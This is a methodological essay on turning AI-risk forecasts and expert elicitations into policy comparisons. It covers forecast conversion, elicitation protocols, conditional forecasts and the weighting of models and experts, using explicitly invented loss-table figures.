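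Shared evidence is less of a problem than copied conclusions. A second doctor who reads the same X-ray adds much more than one who reads only the first doctor's report. If a model's code is public, the analyst can remove the suspected common input and rerun the model. If the forecaster is a panel, the analyst can ask members what they had read, or compare their answers from before and after a publication. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expert panel in the worked example said 0.10 before its members read the fast-progress model and 0.20 afterwards. At 0.10 the panel would prefer waiting, by 10 to 11. Its support for evaluation capacity would then come from the fast-progress model, so it would be misleading to count the panel as independent support for early action. How such an overlap should affect the model weights is a separate decision, which the analyst can't make well without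 first tracing the overlap.

### When to leave a forecast out

Some forecasts can't validly be converted into a probability of the event. LEAP once asked its members what share of the panel would later describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. Suppose the average answer for "rapid" were 25% (an invented figure). The members might all be certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", or they might all see a 25% chance that everybody will. The probability that most of the panel will call progress rapid is close to zero in the first case and 25% in the second. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its presentation of the result after readers pointed out this kind of error. LEAP's question about general AI also depends on the panel's future opinion, but there members gave the probability of a definite outcome, a majority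 vote, so the forecast can be included in the comparison if its definition is stated.

A forecast without a deadline is just as hard to compare with others. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI development would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question, as Portfolio gives it, has no end date, so we can't tell how much of the 10% belongs to the next five years. It is also about the final harm, which the worked example handles in another column.

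Benchmark forecasts fail for a different reason. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is useful evidence that the experts tend to underestimate progress. But no one has established what a score of 33% means for the chance of severe harm, so an analyst would have to invent any figure for that chance.

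In doubtful cases, the analyst can test a forecast by converting it with the lowest and highest multipliers that informed people would defend. Suppose a trend in task length gives a 90% chance that AI systems will be able to handle month-long projects within five years, and informed people put the chance that such a system is also in use and capable of severe harm anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 (invented figures). The converted probability then runs from 0.09 to 0.81. In the invented table, with evaluation capacity leaving harm of 60, the best option changes across that range from waiting to evaluation capacity to licensing, so the forecast adds nothing beyond the choice of multiplier. The analyst should list the forecast as excluded, with the range and the reason, so that someone with better evidence about the multiplier can restore it.

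## Asking experts what each option would change

After conversion, the forecasts supply only the probability of the event in the invented loss table. The other numbers are the cost of each option and the harm it leaves. A trend in task length or a model of AI research contains no information about licences or testing staff, so those numbers usually have to come from people who know how rules and institutions work.

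The ranking can depend as much on experts' answers about what each option would change as on the forecast. At the expert panel's probability of 0.20, waiting has an expected loss of 20, and evaluation capacity has an expected loss of 5 + 0.20 × the harm it leaves (all figures for the three options are invented). Evaluation capacity therefore ranks first only if the harm it leaves is below 75. The table uses 60, but with the fast-progress modellers' estimate of 85, the panel would wait.

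This sum is worth doing before inviting any experts because it shows which of their answers need the most care. Under the panel's forecast, licensing couldn't rank first even if it left no harm, since its cost alone is 20 and the total loss for evaluation capacity is 17. Under the base-rate model, evaluation capacity can't beat waiting, because its cost of 5 already equals the entire expected loss from waiting. Under the fast-progress model, evaluation capacity would have to leave less than 45 to overtake licensing, and the table lists 85. The experts should therefore spend most of their time on the 60 in the panel's column.

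### Running an elicitation

Structured elicitation is a set procedure for getting numerical estimates from experts without letting the most senior or most talkative person decide them. The organiser first chooses the experts, who usually need to come from more than one profession. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that panels on biological risk need biosecurity experts who can say what a benchmark score means in practice, weapons experts who can judge whether a threat is realistic, and biodefence practitioners who know how well the barriers work. A panel on evaluation capacity would need people who test AI systems, officials who have set up an agency, and people who would lose out if a release were delayed.

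Skilled forecasters probably belong on the panel too, even if they know little about the subject. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports how 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the result of a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus, one group with the internet only and the other with language models as well. The median virologist expected 40% of the group with language models to complete the three core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. Only 5.2% did, slightly fewer than the 6.6% in the internet-only group. The virologists knew the laboratory work best but made the least accurate predictions. With 17 virologists and one trial, the ordering of the forecasters is far from certain, but a loss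 table needs the same kind of forecast, about what an intervention changes.

The experts then practise on calibration questions to which only the organiser knows the answers. For the evaluation option, the organiser might ask how long past regulators took to hire their first fifty specialists. If the experts give ranges that they are 90% sure of, the true value should fall inside about nine times in ten, but people usually find that their ranges are too narrow. Their answers can also help to weight the experts later. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* considers calibration training especially important for biological risk, where sophisticated modern attacks have a base rate of effectively zero, whereas experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident records.

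Next, each expert writes down a first estimate before hearing anyone else's. The organiser circulates the estimates without names, the group discusses why they differ, and everyone revises in private. The discussion is mostly useful for finding people who read the question differently or who know something the others don't. The organiser should record the reasons for each final figure and for any change, because a later reader can check a reason, such as the agency needing two years to hire, but can do very little with a figure like 60 on its own.

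Delphi is the oldest of the well-known protocols, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies to harm from language models. In the Sheffield protocol, the group instead agrees on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

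| | Delphi | IDEA | Sheffield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous, through the organiser's summaries | Open discussion after private first estimates | Open discussion, led by a facilitator, after private first estimates |
| Final answer | Median and spread of the last round | Average of the private second estimates | One probability distribution that the group agrees on |
| Best suited to | Large panels in many places | Small groups with many quantities to estimate | A few quantities that matter a great deal |

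IDEA seems the best fit for comparing options because it keeps each expert's revised estimate. The Sheffield protocol produces a single agreed distribution, which hides the disagreement that the later steps are meant to test, although the organiser can publish the experts' private estimates next to it.

Since experts have little time, some researchers have used language models to simulate them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, records concern that this method has had little validation and strong interest in finding out whether it works. One study it cites produced cybersecurity risk estimates that were internally coherent and pointed in plausible directions but could still be wrong. For now, a simulated panel is better for finding badly worded questions than for filling in the harm column.

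### A question that yields 60 and 85

Suppose the invented government wants the harm left by evaluation capacity. It could ask:

> In January 2027 the government sets up an evaluation body with 200 technical staff and early access to new AI systems, but no power to block a release. AI progress follows the attached description. By the end of 2031, a developer deploys an AI system capable of severe harm. If the harm would average 100 without any government action, what would it average with the evaluation body in place? Give the lowest and highest plausible values, your best estimate, and how sure you are that the true value lies within that range.

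Each expert answers the same question once for each model's world, with only the description of the world changed. In the panel's world, evaluators have time to design new tests between generations of AI systems. In the fast-progress world, AI systems do much of the research, and each generation arrives before the tests for the last one are ready. Experts should also answer for worlds they consider unlikely, because someone who finds the fast-progress model absurd may still know how long it takes to build a test.

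The organiser can also split the answer into steps (invented figures).

| | Panel's world | Fast-progress world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the danger in time | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Share of the harm avoided if they do | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harm avoided, out of 100 | 40 | 15 |
| Harm left | 60 | 85 |

Split this way, the answers show that the whole difference between 60 and 85 comes from whether the evaluators are in time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* takes the same approach on a larger scale, linking many judgements in one causal model. For each of several levels of AI capability, experts estimate the parameters of a scenario that leads to harm. The analyst can then simulate the scenario with values drawn from the experts' ranges to see how widely the total risk varies.

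The question asks for the average because experts asked for a best estimate often give the most likely value. Suppose that in the fast-progress world evaluation capacity leaves harm of 40 in nine cases out of ten and 490 in the tenth. The average is 85, but an expert thinking of the typical case would say 40. Using 40 would give evaluation capacity an expected loss of 29 under the fast-progress model and rank it ahead of licensing, at 32, because the expert left out the worst case.

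Questions to experts should describe the policy option in as much detail as the future world in which it would apply. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi with 272 experts, 214 of whom finished. The experts considered whichever of 24 risks they knew about and gave the probability of different levels of harm over five years, first under business as usual and then with "pragmatic mitigations". For dangerous AI capabilities, the mean probability of a catastrophe, meaning more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or something comparably bad, was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. The researchers described the mitigations only as pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, because they feared that details such as a share of GDP would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different sets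 of policies, and they didn't ask about costs or about which measures would work. The result suggests that these experts think policy can help a good deal, but a government can't use it to decide whether to license developers or test their systems.

### What panels have said about AI risk and policy

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, comes much closer to what a loss table needs. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates under stated conditions. The median expert gave the following answers.

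| Condition | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening by sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and a requirement that developers keep the most advanced models closed. Together with the screening, they leave 0.4/1.25, or 32%, of the risk. That would be 32 out of 100 in the loss table, though it is only a ratio of medians. The institute fixed the AI capability before adding the measures, so the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% doesn't depend on how fast anyone thinks AI will improve. But the 0.4% covers several measures at once, so we can't use it to rank safeguards against screening.

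Conditional answers can also remain useful when a capability forecast is wrong. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts had already estimated the annual risk in that case at 1.5%, and that estimate still applied.

The 1.5% estimate may not have been right. Parry and colleagues resurveyed 65 of their 77 forecasters after the laboratory trial, and the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. One panel had underestimated how soon AI would pass a test, and the other had overestimated how much AI would help a novice with laboratory work. An analyst who scaled up every expert estimate to correct the first error would have made the second worse.

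The ninth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked experts for forecasts under different scenarios for AI progress rather than under different policies. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave these probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years.

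| By | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These probabilities already include the help that experts expect from policy. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some forecasters wrote that warning events would lead to protective rules before so many people died. If an analyst used the figures as the risk from waiting, with one column for a cautious model and one for the fast-progress model, waiting would look safer than the experts think it is.

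### When adopting a policy is evidence about the world

A forecast of what will happen if a government adopts a policy can differ from a forecast of what the policy will do. Governments adopt policies for reasons, so the adoption itself is evidence about the world. Someone who hears that a country has just bought a thousand fire engines should expect more fires there, even though fire engines don't cause fires.

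In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, ran a two-day workshop on AI policy. About 20 subject experts and professional forecasters took part, and an average of five or six answered each question. One policy they considered would have restricted language models' access to their own APIs, the interfaces through which software calls a model. The median forecast put the chance that AI agents would start to improve themselves recursively at 90% without such restrictions and 67% with them. Metaculus concluded that people worried about self-improving agents could have a large effect by making the policy more likely.

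Some of the 23-point gap may not be caused by the API policy. The participants gave the policy a 7% chance of adoption by 2027, so a world that has it is already unusual, perhaps because its government is unusually careful. They gave a 5% chance to the policy being in force together with a ban on releasing powerful models openly, and with both in force they put the chance of recursive self-improvement at 60%. If these medians are consistent with each other, five in seven of the worlds with API restrictions also have the ban. The chance across all worlds with API restrictions was 67%, so it would have to be about 85% in those without the ban. That figure is a rough illustration, since medians from five or six people may well be inconsistent, but it suggests that most of the apparent benefit could come from the ban or from the kind of world that adopts both.

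A policy can also look worse than it is if it is more likely to be adopted after things have gone wrong. Participants in the same workshop put the chance of American limits on computing power for training by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% if none did.

A small example with invented figures shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the world is either alarming or calm, and the chance of the event without licensing averages 0.20 across the two, matching the panel's figure. Unlike in the main example, licensing halves the chance in each kind of world.

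| | Alarming world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this world | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Chance that the government licenses developers | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Chance of the event without licensing | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Chance of the event with licensing | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The probability that the world is alarming and the government licenses is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, and the probability that the world is calm and the government licenses is 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15. Half of the worlds with licensing are therefore alarming, so the chance of the event given licensing is the average of 0.25 and 0.05, or 15%. Only one in seven of the worlds without licensing is alarming, so the chance of the event without licensing is about 16%. A forecaster who knew every number in the table would correctly answer 15% and 16%, which would make licensing seem almost useless.

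The effect of the policy comes from giving each kind of world the same probability whatever the government chooses:

P(event if the government chooses an option) = sum over worlds of P(world) × P(event in that world under the option)

With licensing, this is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 10%. Without licensing, it is 20%. With the conditional forecasts in the loss formula, evaluation capacity still ranks first, and its lead over licensing grows from 5 points to almost 9.

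Conditional forecasts can understate or overstate a policy's effect, depending on why governments adopt it. If governments mostly act after bad news, the forecasts understate the effect. If careful and capable governments are the ones that adopt the policy, the forecasts overstate its effect by including the benefits of everything else those governments do well.

Better wording can mostly keep experts from confusing a law's effects with those of the events that led to it. The organiser can ask them to suppose that a licensing law passes by one vote on a stated day, and then that it fails by one vote, with everything before that day the same. Or the organiser can ask about alarming and calm worlds separately and then average the answers. Asking experts to assume a particular model's pace of AI progress also helps, but isn't enough, because an alarming incident can push a government to act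 at any pace.

### Wording, selection and answers inside one model

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the "slow" scenario in LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress was ambitious. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load some dishwashers. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so a future with even less progress would count as slow. He agreed that the report should have said so. The institute later also cleared up the confusion between a share of the panel and a probability. Its 23% for "rapid" is the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose that label.

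If an analyst used a scenario like LEAP's "slow" one to describe the base-rate model's world, they might be asking experts about AI systems more advanced than that model expects. The experts would then probably say that evaluators miss more, which would make evaluation capacity look less useful than it should.

The form of the answer can matter even more than the scenario. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of rare events, such as a lightning strike. Murphy considers this a problem of measuring very small probabilities, which he distinguishes from framing in general. This is a good reason to compare options by asking how much harm out of 100 would remain, as the sample question does, instead of asking for a tiny absolute risk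 under each option and dividing one by the other.

A panel's answers also depend on who agrees to join. The Delphi on 24 risks included people who volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 experts whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. Worried experts probably overstate the harm from waiting, which favours licensing. People who build evaluations for a living may overstate what evaluations achieve, which favours evaluation capacity. Because these errors can shift the ranking in different directions, the organiser should report the answers by professional group as well as for the whole panel.

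The hardest error to spot occurs when experts answer carefully within one model, because their estimates leave out the chance that the model is wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* states that its experts' confidence intervals express their uncertainty "within the bounds of the model". Suppose the panel's experts all assume that evaluators can keep up, and estimate that evaluation capacity would leave harm at 60, with a range from 50 to 70 (invented figures). The whole range is below 75, the point at which the panel would switch to waiting, so evaluation capacity looks safe. If evaluators can't keep up, the remaining harm is 85, which is above that point.

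The organiser can ask the same experts how likely AI systems are to overtake the evaluators, even if progress is otherwise as the panel expects. If they say 30%, the average harm left rises to 67.5, and evaluation capacity still ranks first under the panel's forecast. The panel should wait if they put the likelihood above 60%.

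## Setting weights for models and experts

Once experts have supplied the costs and the remaining harm, each model has its own column of expected losses, and the columns can rank the options differently. To get one ranking, the analyst gives each model a weight and averages across each row. Averaging the losses is only one way to combine models, but it shows most directly what the weights do:

combined loss of an option = sum over models of (model weight × expected loss under that model)

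Depending on the weighting scheme, a model's weight may represent the probability that the model is right, how well it has predicted so far, or just a convention.

The simplest scheme gives each of *K* models a weight of 1/*K*. In the invented table, equal weights give a combined loss of 25.7 for licensing, 27.0 for evaluation capacity and 28.3 for waiting. Licensing ranks first even though the panel and the base-rate model both put it last, because its lead of 24 under the fast-progress model outweighs its deficits under the others. Equal weights need no data, and nobody has to argue that a favourite model deserves more. But they give a carelessly built model as much influence as a carefully built one, and the result depends on how many separate models the analyst enters for what may be the same idea.

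### Weights from past predictions

Bayesian model averaging treats the weights as probabilities. The analyst starts with a prior probability for each model and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gave to what later happened. If *y* stands for the observations, the weight of model *k* is:

w_k = p(M_k) × p(y | M_k) / sum over all models j of [p(M_j) × p(y | M_j)]

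If one of the models is true and the priors are right, no other weights do better on average.

AI forecasting doesn't meet that condition. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fast-progress model gave each of ten milestones a 90% chance, a base-rate model gave each 30%, and six of them happened. The likelihoods are 0.9^6 × 0.1^4 and 0.3^6 × 0.7^4, and the second is about 3.3 times the first. With equal priors, the base-rate model would get a weight of 0.77. With a hundred milestones, sixty of which happened, the odds in its favour would be about 150,000 to one. The extra data would make the analyst much more confident in the base-rate model, even though both models missed the observed rate by 30 percentage points.

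Statisticians call a problem *M-open* when the true process is not on the list of models and nobody can write it down. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) explains that, as data accumulate in such a problem, Bayesian averaging puts all the weight on the model closest to the truth, however far off that model is. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) raises the same concern about sets of statistical models written by a language model, since there is no reason to expect the true one among them. The concern also applies to AI forecasts, since nobody claims that Biological Anchors or a trend in task length is the true process behind AI progress.

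The likelihood also depends on details that barely affect a model's predictions. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to a scale of 1,000 barely changes the fitted model, but divides the model's posterior probability by about 100. An expert panel, by contrast, has no likelihood for any event it wasn't asked about.

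Stacking drops the idea that one model is true. It looks for the mixture that would have predicted best, using only probabilities that each model gave without having seen the outcome. With the logarithmic score, the weights are those that maximise:

(1/n) × sum over outcomes i of log [sum over models k of (w_k × p_k(y_i))]

Here p_k(y_i) is the probability that model *k* gave to outcome *i*, and the weights can't be negative and must sum to one. In the example, stacking gives each model half the weight with either ten or a hundred milestones, because the mixture then predicts 60%. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking over Bayesian averaging for M-open problems, though they would prefer to build one larger model that contains the separate ones as special cases. For AI, that might be a growth model with a parameter for how much AI systems speed up research.

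Stacking needs many past outcomes that resemble the event in question. It would have given the fast-progress model a weight of 0.83 if eight of the ten milestones had happened, and 0.17 if four had. Even when the true rate is 60%, chance alone produces a count of at least eight or at most four about one time in three.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In 1969, Bates and Granger proposed weighting forecasts based on their past errors, and economists have done so since. In one of their schemes, a forecast with half the mean squared error of another gets twice the weight. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of this work, reports that a simple average often does better than more complicated weighting schemes. Stock and Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004.

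The milestone example illustrates the usual explanation for why equal weights can beat estimated ones. Suppose the true rate is 70%, so the best weight for the fast-progress model is two thirds. Equal weights predict 60%, an error of 10 points and a squared error of 0.01. Weights estimated by stacking from ten milestones give predictions that are right on average but vary so much that their mean squared error is about 0.02. The analyst would need roughly 20 independent milestones before estimated weights did better than equal ones. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises the analysis by Smith and Wallis (2009), which showed that a simple average can win whenever the ideal weights are close to equal, because there is then little to gain from estimating them.

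Other explanations fit AI at least as well. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes work showing that weights tuned to the past can fail when every model is wrong and the process being forecast changes. AI researchers have changed how they train their systems several times in a decade, so errors from 2022 may be a poor guide to errors in 2030. The paper also describes a suggestion that many forecasts are too weak for the ideal weights to differ much.

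Statisticians still disagree about the cause. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that estimating the weights adds almost no noise to the usual comparison of accuracy. On this account, the noise comes from the underlying models, and two sets of weights must differ by a surprising amount before a test can distinguish them. The practical advice hardly changes. If error in the weights is the problem, an analyst with little data should avoid estimating them, and if noise in the models is the problem, the analyst can't tell from the data which weights were better.

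Estimated weights can do well when there is enough data. The M4 forecasting competition had 100,000 time series, and the second-place method was trained on them to weight nine standard models according to 42 features of a series. Someone forecasting AI has much less data, with only one history of AI and a few dozen resolved questions.

The puzzle is also about accuracy over many forecasts, where the component forecasts are often close together. The hypothetical government makes one decision, with probabilities that range from 0.05 to 0.60. Equal weights may be as accurate as any others and still rank the options differently from weights that are just as defensible. They are a reasonable starting point, but the literature on the puzzle gives no reason to use them alone.

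### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on test questions, called *seed questions*. For each question, an expert usually gives three values, which the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains that the organiser can know the true values beforehand or learn them during the study. The second option suits AI, since an organiser can ask about results due in six months.

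The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If *s_j* is the share that fell into bin *j*, *p_j* the share that should have, and *N* the number of seed questions, the calibration score is:

calibration = P(χ² with 3 degrees of freedom > 2N × sum over bins j of [s_j × ln(s_j / p_j)])

The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this expert by luck. The information score measures how much narrower the expert's ranges are than a broad background range, so experts can't earn a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, which defends a study of sea-level rise that used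 this method, stresses that the weights came from the tests and not from the experts' ratings of their own expertise.

The weights can change what a government does. Suppose three experts estimate that the harm remaining with evaluation capacity would be 50, 55 and 90 (invented figures). With equal weights, the average is 65 and evaluation capacity ranks first under the panel's forecast. If only the third expert passes the cut-off and so gets all the weight, the estimate is 90 and waiting ranks first.

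The main difficulty for AI is that seed questions are rarely independent. Suppose an expert answers 20 of them, and the true values would have fallen into the bins in the ideal counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1. But one unforeseen advance in training lifts four benchmark scores above her ranges, and the counts become 1, 7, 7 and 5. Her calibration score falls from 1 to about 0.03. With a cut-off of 0.05, her weight drops to zero, although she missed only one development. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) identifies this flaw and proposes a correction. It adds that earlier critics objected to how much the weights depend on the choice of seeds, but did not discuss whether the seeds were related.

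The evidence that these weights improve forecasts is mixed. Cooke and Goossens found that experienced teachers at a technical institution scored much better than students on technical questions, so the test picks up some real expertise. They also compared Cooke's weights with equal weights, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that they judged the results with the same formula and seed questions that had set the weights. Cooke's supporters also cite tests on new questions. More seed questions give better estimates of skill, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) points out that they take up the experts' time. A panel with only an afternoon may do better to discuss why its estimates differ.

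### Does a good record earn more weight?

People often argue that forecasters who have predicted AI progress well so far should get more weight on AI risk. This argument assumes that differences in forecasters' accuracy reflect skill and that the skill carries over to questions about the distant future.

The best test so far is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the inputs that Hadshar put into the Direct Approach. In the tournament, superforecasters and specialists answered questions about threats to humanity over short and long periods. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations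 apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing the better group would have. Even so, the median did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

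On AI the groups did differ. The table shows the average probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
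| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How much extra weight the experts should get depends on how the analyst interprets these four results. If the results are treated as independent, the product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times that of the superforecasters', and Bayesian averaging from equal priors gives the experts a weight of 0.98. But all four results depend on how fast language models improved. If the analyst counts them as a single observation of average strength, the ratio is about 2.8 and the weight is 0.74. Another scheme, which *Forecast combinations* credits to Bunn (1975), changes the weights less. It sets each weight to the probability that a forecaster will be the closest next time. An analyst who starts as if each group had already been closest on five questions would give the experts 9/14, or 0.64.

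Different seed questions would favour superforecasters. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Superforecasters also predicted the result of the laboratory trial with novices more accurately than virologists did. So experts seem to deserve more weight on how fast benchmark scores will rise, but perhaps not on how much harm or benefit will follow.

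The second assumption, that skill carries over, has less support. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters may still be better judges of the distant future, but their views span the same range as everyone else's, so weighting people by accuracy would barely change the group's average estimate of long-run risk.

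Short-run questions also can't settle a long-run dispute between people who agree about the short run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed either side's views. Even if every short-run question had been about AI, the scores might have shown little about which side was right.

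More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that general AI exists, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the odds shift towards the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, they shift towards the superforecasters by only about 9% (0.99/0.91). A government that waits for these results before setting the weights may therefore learn very little unless the alarming outcome happens.

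Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that there is no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers' knowledge of the subject against superforecasters' skill at forecasting. Nobody can check either group's accuracy on general AI, because it hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions of AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

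### Weights from judgement

When the record is this limited, most analysts rely on their own judgement of how likely each model is to be right. Epoch AI did this in its 2023 review, which is now useful mainly for showing how far informed people can differ. Eight staff members weighted five models by how likely they thought each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and the institute then averaged the weights.

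Epoch AI justified a weighted average with the law of total probability:

P(event) = sum over models of P(model's assumptions hold) × P(event | model's assumptions hold)

The published weights are enough to work out what each person's judgement implied. The calculation below takes the two people with the lowest and highest results and multiplies the weight they gave each model by that model's probability of transformative or general AI by 2050.

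| Model | Probability by 2050 | Weight, respondent 5 | Weight, respondent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors | 47% | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Insights model, which extends the past rate of discoveries in AI | 8% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Whole brain emulation, which dates the simulation of a human brain | 25% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Phase transitions, which extends past jumps in economic growth | 8% | 0.29 | 0.08 |
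| Weighted average | | 15.9% | 40.5% |

The eight colleagues' judgements ranged from about 16% to 41%, and Epoch AI's own pooled figure was 27%. The top of the range is Respondent 3's 40.9%, calculated after rescaling published weights that sum to 0.99 because of rounding. Almost all of the spread comes from the weight on Biological Anchors, since all eight gave very little weight to the only other model with a figure above 11%. If 16% and 41% were probabilities of the invented government's event, and evaluation capacity left harm of 60, evaluation capacity would rank first at 16% and licensing would rank first at 41%.

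The same staff also weighted five judgement-based forecasts, including the Metaculus crowd's. These ran from 40% to 63% by 2050, so any weighted average had to fall within that range. Weights matter little when forecasts are close, so it helps to check the spread before debating the weights.

Forecasts have since moved much earlier. AI Impacts' median date for machines that can do every task moved from about 2060 in its 2022 survey to 2042 now, and Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates of prediction markets and compute models in the 2030s. The targets are not identical, but many central estimates now fall before 2050. None of the five models gave more than a 47% probability by 2050, so no weighting of them could have produced a median that early. Matching the newer forecasts required adding a model.

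The main weakness of using credences as weights is that the law of total probability works only if exactly one model's assumptions hold. Someone might give the invented fast-progress model 0.3, the panel 0.3 and the base-rate model 0.1, leaving 0.3 for "none of these". Rescaling the three weights to sum to one implicitly assumes that the event is as likely in the leftover cases as in the others. The analyst should record the leftover share, because a large one is a reason to look for a missing model.

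### Counting near-copies once

Suppose someone adds a second base-rate model to the invented table. It uses the same historical record as the first, with slightly different bookkeeping, and gives the same losses. Each of the four entries now gets a weight of one quarter.

| | Three models | Base-rate model entered twice |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing now | **25.7** | 24.5 |
| Building evaluation capacity | 27.0 | **22.25** |
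| Waiting | 28.3 | 22.5 |

Evaluation capacity and waiting both overtake licensing, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Entering the panel twice would also put evaluation capacity first, by 24.5 to 25.25. Of the three models, only the fast-progress model can be entered twice without licensing losing its lead.

Climate scientists have the same problem, because modelling centres share code and a large ensemble contains fewer independent models than its size suggests. One remedy is to reduce a model's weight according to how closely it resembles the others. If *s_ij* is the similarity of models *i* and *j*, from 0 for unrelated models to 1 for identical ones, a simple version is:

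w_i ∝ 1 / (1 + sum over the other models j of s_ij)

Two identical base-rate models then share one model's weight. The combined loss of licensing returns to 25.7, and licensing ranks first again.

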